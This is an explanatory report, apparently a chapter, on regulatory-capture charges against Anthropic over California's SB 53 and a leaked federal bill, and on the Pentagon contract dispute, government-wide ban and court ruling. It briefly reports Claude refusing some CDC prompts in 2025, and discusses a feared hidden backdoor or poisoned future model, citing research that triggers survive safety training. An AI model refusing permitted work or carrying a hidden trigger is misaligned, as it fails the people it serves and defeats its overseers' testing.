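The economist George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Most economists had previously seen regulation as a remedy for market failures, or as a well-meant policy that sometimes went wrong. He argued that politicians can supply subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and controls on prices in exchange for votes and money from companies.

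An industry can outlobby the public because its gains are concentrated in a few companies. If a rule brings ten companies $100 million each and costs every American $3, each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting over $3. In one of his tests, Stigler used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

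The theory predicts that Anthropic will seek rules that burden smaller rivals more than itself. Compliance costs can do this without an explicit ban on newcomers. Suppose a safety law cost every developer a hypothetical $5 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, would pay about 0.07% of its revenue, while a startup with $50 million in revenue would pay 10%. A company of Anthropic's size could therefore support the law and benefit from it overall, even while complaining about the paperwork.

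### Whom does SB 53 burden?

SB 53's two thresholds are more than 10²⁶ operations of computation used to train a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None |
| A model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
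| A model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks; fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Because of the revenue threshold, the law does roughly the opposite of what the capture charge predicts. The startup in the example above has no compliance costs unless it trains an enormous model, and even then it is exempt from the most expensive duties. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He overstated slightly in saying that the law applies only to the very largest companies, since a smaller developer also has some duties if it trains a big enough model, though it would first need the money to train one.

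Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments, and few companies that can spend that much are small. This estimate is based on an assumed price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip when California passed the law. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that during real training, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours.

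The lobbying over SB 53 doesn't fit the claim of regulatory capture either. If the bill protected large developers, they should have wanted it, but Anthropic was the only one that supported it. Technology trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed it. Its sponsors were advocacy groups such as Encode, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

A narrower charge, that Anthropic backs rules it can follow more easily than some rivals can, remains plausible. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish kinds of documents that Anthropic already published voluntarily, so compliance cost it less than it would cost a large rival that hadn't. OpenAI and Google also had such documents, though, which limits the advantage. Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It asked for changes to that bill,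 and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Anthropic seems to prefer rules it can easily follow, which is common among companies and falls short of trying to keep out competitors.

### How rules for large developers can spread

The best argument for Sacks's side is that a law can cover more companies after it passes. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for training computation covers more of them every year. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's policymakers that as such thresholds age, they may keep covering models that no longer deserve special attention or miss smaller models that have become dangerous. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. It might not, or it might lower the revenue threshold after an accident. It is also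 easier to extend an existing safety regulator's authority than to create a regulator.

Sacks made this argument himself in October 2026, about a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's. Sacks said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

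That is a much better objection than the one he made a year earlier. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost would fall to $3.5 million in four years. How much this matters depends on the law's other limits. With a revenue threshold like California's, a startup could exceed 10²⁵ operations and still avoid the main duties.

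### Can fear sell a product?

Sacks also said that the alleged strategy relied on fear. Warnings about AI can be good advertising, because a company that says its technology might transform or endanger the world implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. The warnings may also make customers want a careful supplier, and Anthropic can offer itself as one.

Anthropic's commercial success has made the suspicion of regulatory capture more plausible. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him about the danger of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, while preparing to sell shares and advertising a $30 trillion market. An industry-wide slowdown tends to preserve companies' current positions, which benefits the leader most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026)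 mentions that Anthropic is accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for supporting regulation.

The best reply is that Anthropic has made sacrifices that are hard to explain as regulatory capture. It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei says meant giving up significant revenue. It publicly opposed an administration that was one of its customers. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require embedded outside evaluators and limit how quickly developers may use a new model to improve the next. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait at once and delayed the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks.

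A leading company that wanted only to preserve its lead would wait for a rule that also bound its rivals. Still, 14 days is much less than 60, and Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the news. People can also profit from a warning they believe. Clark and Amodei were writing about the dangers of AI systems in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so they can hardly have invented the fear to sell Claude. The rules they propose could still be bad despite their sincerity, and have to be judged on their text.

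### What Anthropic has asked Congress for

Until 2026, Anthropic's federal proposals were mostly about disclosure. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that frontier models should be tested and audited like cars, airplanes and drugs, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as its proposed framework.

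Then Politico obtained the bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would inspect developers, who could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

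Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identified several weaknesses:

- Evaluators would need no license and would have no standards to meet, so they might compete to offer developers the easiest audit.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.
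- The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- The bill would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

This draft is the strongest evidence of capture against Anthropic, though not of the kind Sacks alleged. Hardly any of it burdens small rivals. It benefits the regulated company directly, because inspectors are weak, the government must meet a high bar before acting, and no stricter state law applies. This also fits Stigler's theory, which covers any regulation that an industry shapes for its own benefit. Hashim read the draft as coming from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted and that now wanted protection.

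Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended parts of the draft bill in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the risk thresholds came directly from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as large as halting a model. His concern about abuse was reasonable after what the government had done to Anthropic that year. He accepted that the preemption language needed changes and that the thresholds probably needed another look. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, because he thought slow court review of costs and benefits suits ordinary workplace hazards better than irreversible accidents. He thought the government should be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards.

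### Does the charge fit the companies that wanted preemption?

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, and other large technology companies and investors have also pressed for preemption. Their public argument is serious. Developers don't train a separate model for each state, so a state rule about training can change the product for the entire country, as an article in Lawfare explains. Krishnan made the same complaint about California. The argument applies less well to SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information and lets them decide how to train.

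Whether these companies are guilty of capture depends on the definition. If capture means raising costs for smaller rivals, the charge fits them badly, because preemption frees startups too. If it means shaping policy for the industry's benefit, the charge fits them at least as well as it fits Anthropic. The moratorium would have removed the states' rules for ten years without replacing them, so developers would have gained a great deal and taken on no duties in return. In Stigler's terms, that is a more obvious favor to an industry than SB 53, which imposes costs on the company that supported it.

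OpenAI later offered more, publishing a federal framework in June 2026 that included obligations for developers. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the obligations depended on. If Congress adopted the finished parts first, developers would get the benefit of preemption before anyone had worked out their obligations.

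Sacks has interests of his own. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence in government, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered policy to the industry's benefit. Venture capitalists invest in startups like the ones he defended. His interests don't make him wrong about startups, just as Hoffman's stake doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic, but a test based on who profits would implicate nearly everyone in the argument.

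### The December 2025 order and its results

Trump signed his order against state AI laws two months after Sacks's post. The order relies on lawsuits and federal agencies because a president cannot cancel a state law alone, and agencies can override state laws only where Congress has given them the power.

The order says that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false answers. It also directed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a law for Congress that would replace state rules with a federal framework. The draft was to leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety.

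The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026 and in April joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March, and by June lawmakers of both parties were working on a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws on frontier safety and, in return, require outside evaluation of frontier developers. Congress had not passed it when Anthropic's weaker draft leaked in October.

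Trump's order has not stopped states from regulating frontier developers. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, within two weeks of the order, and Illinois has since added SB 315. By October, Hashim expected stronger state laws to follow soon.

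## How did a dispute over contract terms become a government-wide ban on Anthropic?

While Sacks was accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon was negotiating with the company over what the military could do with Claude. Those talks eventually did Anthropic far more harm than anything Sacks posted. The two sides agree on most of what happened, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its August 2026 order.

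### What the Pentagon had already accepted

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its D.C. Circuit case, the company trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that ordinary Claude might refuse to handle.

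Military users also had looser terms than the public. By January 2026, their usage policy let them analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon granted Anthropic its Top Secret clearance, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data and signed the July 2025 agreement.

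Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions. Once a contractor has installed Claude Gov on a military system, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block an answer. If a military unit broke the terms, Anthropic would probably learn about it only from a customer or a newspaper.

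### Why Anthropic kept two prohibitions

Anthropic dates the change in the Pentagon's position to September 2025, when the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million personnel access to leading AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing any lawful use by the department and its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of these restrictions. The California court's order identifies the two that Anthropic kept but doesn't list the ones it dropped.

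Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Claude makes mistakes, and in a weapon that selects and kills its own targets, a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. In a letter to the court, dozens of AI researchers at OpenAI and Google made the same point about current AI systems in general, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic, although Google has also invested in it.

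Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main reason was legal. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records of people's movements, purchases and public posts. No agency has enough analysts to read them all, which protects most people in practice. A model could read them all and profile each person without anyone breaking a law.

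The Pentagon has said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. If it had no such plans, the prohibitions would have made little immediate difference, and either side could argue that the other should therefore give way. The dispute was over who would get to decide if the plans changed.

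### From negotiation to ultimatum

Between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, Amodei exchanged polite emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, who led the talks for the Pentagon. On January 15, Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail and wrote that they came from knowledge of how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

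One proposal caused trouble later. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operational decisions. The two accounts could describe the same offer. Anthropic may have seen its willingness to grant exceptions as flexibility, but an officer who had to phone the company during an operation would be asking its permission.

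In the strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth ruled out one of the compromises. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put any-lawful-use language into every contract for AI services. Before the memo, the Pentagon could have made an exception for Anthropic without contradicting its own policy. Michael was now negotiating over a limit that Hegseth, his superior, had forbidden in general.

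In the memo, Hegseth also told the department to approach trade-offs as if it were at war, and to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons depended on the opposite judgment. Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" in the same paragraph as the any-lawful-use requirement, so he treated a developer's usage policy and a model's political slant as similar defects. But he named no company and set no penalty for refusing the term. He also told programs to build systems whose components they could replace quickly, which should make it easier to switch AI vendors.

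The dispute also became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. News reports relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Hegseth, referring to the talks with Anthropic, said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both complained about the publicity in their emails.

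On February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the any-lawful-use term, although his own memo had given the department until July.

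He attached two threats to the deadline. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

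The threats make sense as bargaining, because either one would have hurt Anthropic if it refused. They are much harder to reconcile as judgments about Claude. The laws on supply chain risk are about sabotage, and an official who feared that Anthropic might sabotage its models would hardly want to force the company to keep delivering them. An official can reasonably think that a product is essential and its maker is difficult, but those laws don't address that problem. Michael didn't write the risk analysis behind the designation until March 2, six days after Hegseth had threatened to impose it.

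Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But he said that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do. He said the company could not "in good conscience" accept the demand, and again acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose contractors that suited it better.

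Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. In a post on Truth Social, he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and said the government would never do business with the company again. He gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase Claude out. He threatened to use the full power of the presidency against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that military contractors could no longer deal with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time.

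### The three measures

People often call all of this "the ban", but the government took three different measures. The third consisted of two designations under separate laws.

| Measure | Who had to comply | What they had to stop | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Every federal agency | Using Anthropic's technology | None cited |
| Hegseth's contractor ban, February 27 | Every company that does business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded |
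| Designation dated March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Buying from Anthropic, directly or through subcontractors | Section 3252 |
| Designation dated March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors, for a wider range of technology purchases | Buying from Anthropic, directly or through subcontractors | Section 4713 |

Trump's order had the fastest effect. The same day, the GSA said it would suspend Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The next day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. By the following week, the Treasury had stopped using Anthropic's products, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had sent Anthropic stop-work orders. State Department staff were told in internal messages "to cancel everything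 with Anthropic ASAP".

These agencies had no part in the argument over weapons and surveillance. Outside the Pentagon talks, the main complaint the government later raised about Claude's performance came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version had refused some prompts in 2025 and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon, which had started the dispute, gave itself six months to stop using Claude, while several civilian agencies stopped within days.

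Congress had already created a formal way to exclude a supplier from the whole government. The law that contains section 4713 also set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that manages supply chain risks. Anthropic points out that a section 4713 designation can lead the council to consider a government-wide exclusion. The designation that could have started that process is dated four days after Trump announced a government-wide ban.

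The contractor ban was the broadest measure. Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to run its online store. It would also have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing to the Pentagon and, according to Anthropic's court disclosures, each own at least 10% of Anthropic.

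Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban and argued that the post had no legal effect on its own. But Hegseth still had not withdrawn the post when the California court ruled in August, and several law firms had warned clients that it might be far-reaching. Contractors could not safely ignore it, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could punish a company that kept working with Anthropic by denying it new contracts.

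The formal designations came last, after announcements that had presented the matter as settled. Hegseth's notices were dated March 3 and reached Anthropic on March 4. Section 4713 normally entitles a company to the reasons for a proposed designation and 30 days to respond, but Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent national security needs. By March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to add the restriction to current and future contracts.

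The Pentagon was still negotiating to buy from Anthropic while it was trying to exclude the company. On the morning of March 4, a day after the date on the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The White House described the conflict as a question of democratic authority. Its spokesperson, Liz Huston, told Bloomberg that Trump would never let a "radical left, woke company" put the country at risk by telling the military how to operate. Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*. He is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it can't expect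 to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

This argument has merit. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a program, but neither can replace the head of Anthropic. Limits in separate contracts also add up. A commander whose planning software uses models from five developers might have to check five lists of prohibited uses, and each developer can revise its list when its contract comes up for renewal.

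Anthropic replies that a seller may limit what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the limits can go elsewhere. At the start of its brief, it accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, negotiate terms and manage subcontractors. The company says it sued over the penalties, not the loss of a customer.

The two positions are compatible as long as another supplier exists. If officials decide to use AI for a lawful military purpose and Anthropic declines to supply Claude for it, they can buy a different model. That leaves officials with authority over military operations and Anthropic with authority over its own product. Amodei repeatedly offered this outcome, and Hegseth described it himself when he said he had many other vendors.

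The positions conflict when the military can't do without a particular seller, because that seller's refusal then determines what the military can do. The Pentagon depended on Claude to some extent. Anthropic says department officials had called it "far and away the best" model, and Hegseth allowed six months for the transition. The US also attacked Iran shortly after the break, which was a bad time to replace software. But if Claude was irreplaceable, the appropriate response was to use the Defense Production Act, or to ask Congress for another power to secure the supply, because excluding Anthropic would have left the military without the model.

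"Veto" is also a misleading word for a promise that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce technically. The company's real leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model if it thought the Pentagon had broken its terms. This mattered because models become outdated quickly, and Hegseth's memo called for new ones within 30 days of their public release. Thayer's institute argues that a vendor's power to withhold technology is a risk even if the vendor has no intention of sabotage. That is true, and a sensible reason to avoid depending on Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

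The authority argument also applies more strongly to the prohibition on surveillance than to the one on letting a model select targets. A manufacturer usually knows how its product fails, and a warning that a model is too unreliable to select targets takes no decision away from elected officials, who can test the model themselves and disagree. On surveillance, Anthropic was mostly arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. Updating the law is Congress's job, and Anthropic was using a contract to impose a limit that Congress had not. A seller is free to do that, but it can't present the limit as a purely technical judgment.

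If the Pentagon had only wanted another vendor, it could have ended the $200 million agreement for its own convenience, without showing that Anthropic had done anything wrong, and declined to give the company new contracts. But Claude Gov came through other contractors' platforms, so to remove it the Pentagon would also have had to negotiate changes with those contractors. Taking Claude out of military systems over six months, and keeping it out of other companies' military work, therefore fits within an ordinary change of vendor, however harsh the label that came with it.

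Several of the penalties went further than that:

- Trump's order cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies that had not asked for the any-lawful-use term and had no use for autonomous weapons.
- The contractor ban covered private business that had nothing to do with the military.
- The designations formally marked an American company as a danger to national security. Ending a contract for convenience implies nothing about the seller's loyalty.
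- Trump threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it did not cooperate while the government was getting rid of its products.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Bloomberg that even if the security concerns were real, the attempts to blacklist the company went far beyond the least restrictive means available. The government could defend a single decision for every agency by arguing that it is one customer and that a president may decide for all of it, but that argument would not justify an order about whom private companies may do business with.

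On February 24, while still giving Anthropic three days to accept the term, Hegseth threatened to cut the company off from other agencies and from the military's partners. The wider penalties therefore did not originate in anger over Amodei's later public refusal.

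## Was the ban punishment for speech or an ordinary buying decision?

Hegseth's threat of February 24 suggests that Anthropic lost its government business because it turned down a contract term. The insults that came with the penalties suggest that officials were punishing the company for its opinions. Much of the litigation depends on which was the real reason, because the Constitution gives a company considerable protection when it criticizes the government but little when it refuses a buyer's terms.

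Anthropic had to make its argument in two courts. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review an exclusion under that section. It challenged everything else (Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the section 3252 designation) in the federal district court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case. The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

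### The rules for a government buyer

The government can generally choose its suppliers and set its terms, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940). It can end many contracts without giving a reason, but it can't end one for an unconstitutional reason. The Supreme Court applied that rule to independent contractors in two 1996 cases.

In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr, a trash hauler in Kansas publicly criticized the county commissioners, who then ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him, even though the commissioners could have ended the contract for no reason. In O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake, a towing company lost its place on a city's list after its owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The Court held that the city could not require political support as a condition of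 such work.

The government can sometimes legally drop a contractor for criticizing it. Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in getting its work done. This is the Pickering test, named after a 1968 case about a teacher whose school board fired him for writing a letter to a newspaper.

In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the requirement controlled what the groups said outside the funded program. By that reasoning, an any-lawful-use term is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge because it concerns what the military does with a product it has bought, but a term that stopped Amodei from writing essays about surveillance would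 not be.

In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that this, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Hegseth's contractor ban also worked through a company's business partners, so the case was useful to Anthropic.

To win a retaliation claim, a company has to prove three things:

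1. It engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
2. The government did something that would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for what the government did.

The government can still win if it proves that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Suppose a town drops a caterer who has criticized the mayor and has also given forty guests food poisoning. The town wins if it would have dropped any caterer for the food poisoning, even if the mayor was glad to drop a critic. It probably loses if another caterer poisoned just as many people and kept the contract. For Anthropic, the equivalent question is what the government would have done to a company that refused the any-lawful-use term and kept quiet about it.

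### Michael's memorandum

The government's written case against Anthropic is a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael finished one business day after Hegseth announced the designation on X. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that it was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also took the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum, evidently the same one.

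Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also feared "drift", meaning that Claude would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. Because nobody can fully inspect how a model works, he thought Claude might contain hidden biases or a backdoor.

He then explained how a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become an unacceptable threat to national security. In his account, the risk rose in four steps:

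1. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It demanded a role in approving operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for its own publicity and became hostile in the press.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly allowed.

The evidence for the last step was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Michael did not explain whether the executive doubted the legality of the use, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. The alleged approval role was the disputed offer to grant exceptions by telephone.

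Most of the government's technical case failed in court. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has no access to a model once it is installed and that the model does not change by itself. Anthropic would have to train a new model to change Claude's behavior, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test that model on prompts resembling its intended uses before approving it.

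On March 17 Michael still told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to installed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

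The remaining fear was that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a future model. This is technically possible. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can carry a hidden trigger that survives ordinary safety training, so the Pentagon's tests might miss one. But any developer could do the same, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. Anthropic differed in that officials said they no longer trusted it, and one reason they gave was what it had told the press. The government's security defense against the speech claim therefore depended partly on that speech.

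### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the case on August 27 without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered. The government's lawyers argued that nothing Anthropic said in connection with a contract negotiation was protected speech. Lin disagreed because the dispute was about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and war and had little to do with the details of one contract. She counted both Amodei's public statements and Anthropic's private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech. The government did not deny that its measures would discourage others from speaking.

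Lin relied mainly on what officials had written as evidence of motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael complained in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The timing also counted against the government. The Pentagon had used Claude for two years under the same two prohibitions, and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth then announced the penalties on social media before the formal process began. Lin thought this made little sense unless the government was trying to make an example of a critic.

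Some of this evidence is more ambiguous than she allowed. Both posts accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which she read as a complaint about public pressure. But both posts complained about the contract. Trump objected to the company's terms of service in the same sentence, and Hegseth wrote that the company's real aim was a veto over military operations.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. Lin answered that the prohibitions had not worried the Pentagon before. She also cited a filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights, and concluded that Anthropic would have faced the penalties even if it had accepted the term. This is the weakest step in her reasoning, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way to avoid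 them on February 24. Accepting the term would also have given officials less reason to distrust the company.

The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from Michael's friendly emails. The government's lawyers asked why the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements if the ban was about speech. Lin replied that officials seemed willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public.

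The emails also fit a third explanation, that Hegseth was punishing the refusal itself. On this reading, his threats of February 24 were meant to make Anthropic sign, and carrying them out showed other developers what would happen if they refused. That is neither an ordinary buying decision nor, strictly, retaliation for speech. The First Amendment gives a company little protection against it, since there is no general constitutional right to reject a buyer's terms without consequences. A company is protected mostly by procurement law, which limits officials' grounds for excluding a supplier.

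Lin found that a ban reaching into private business went well beyond buying, so she did not apply the Pickering test. That test is more lenient toward the government and can apply when it acts as an employer or a buyer. She added that the government would have lost under it too. When she asked the government's lawyer at oral argument whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

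Lin also had to address a recent decision in the government's favor by the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court. That court had upheld a Trump order affecting federal employees' unions, despite hostile remarks in accompanying talking points, because the order itself had a legitimate security purpose. Lin said Anthropic's case was different because the hostility toward the company appeared in the orders themselves.

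#### Notice and the limits of section 3252

The due process claim was simpler. The government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied that rule to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". Anthropic saw Michael's reasons only after it sued. With earlier notice, it could have told him that it had no access to installed models.

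Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and found nothing covert about a company openly listing the uses it will not allow. Under the government's reading, a defense secretary could apply the label to any vendor he found arrogant or difficult.

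Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, saying a reorganization had given his office the job. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin refused to assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision with better information. She also found that the stated reasons were a pretext, partly because officials were later discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's new Mythos model.

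#### What the government won

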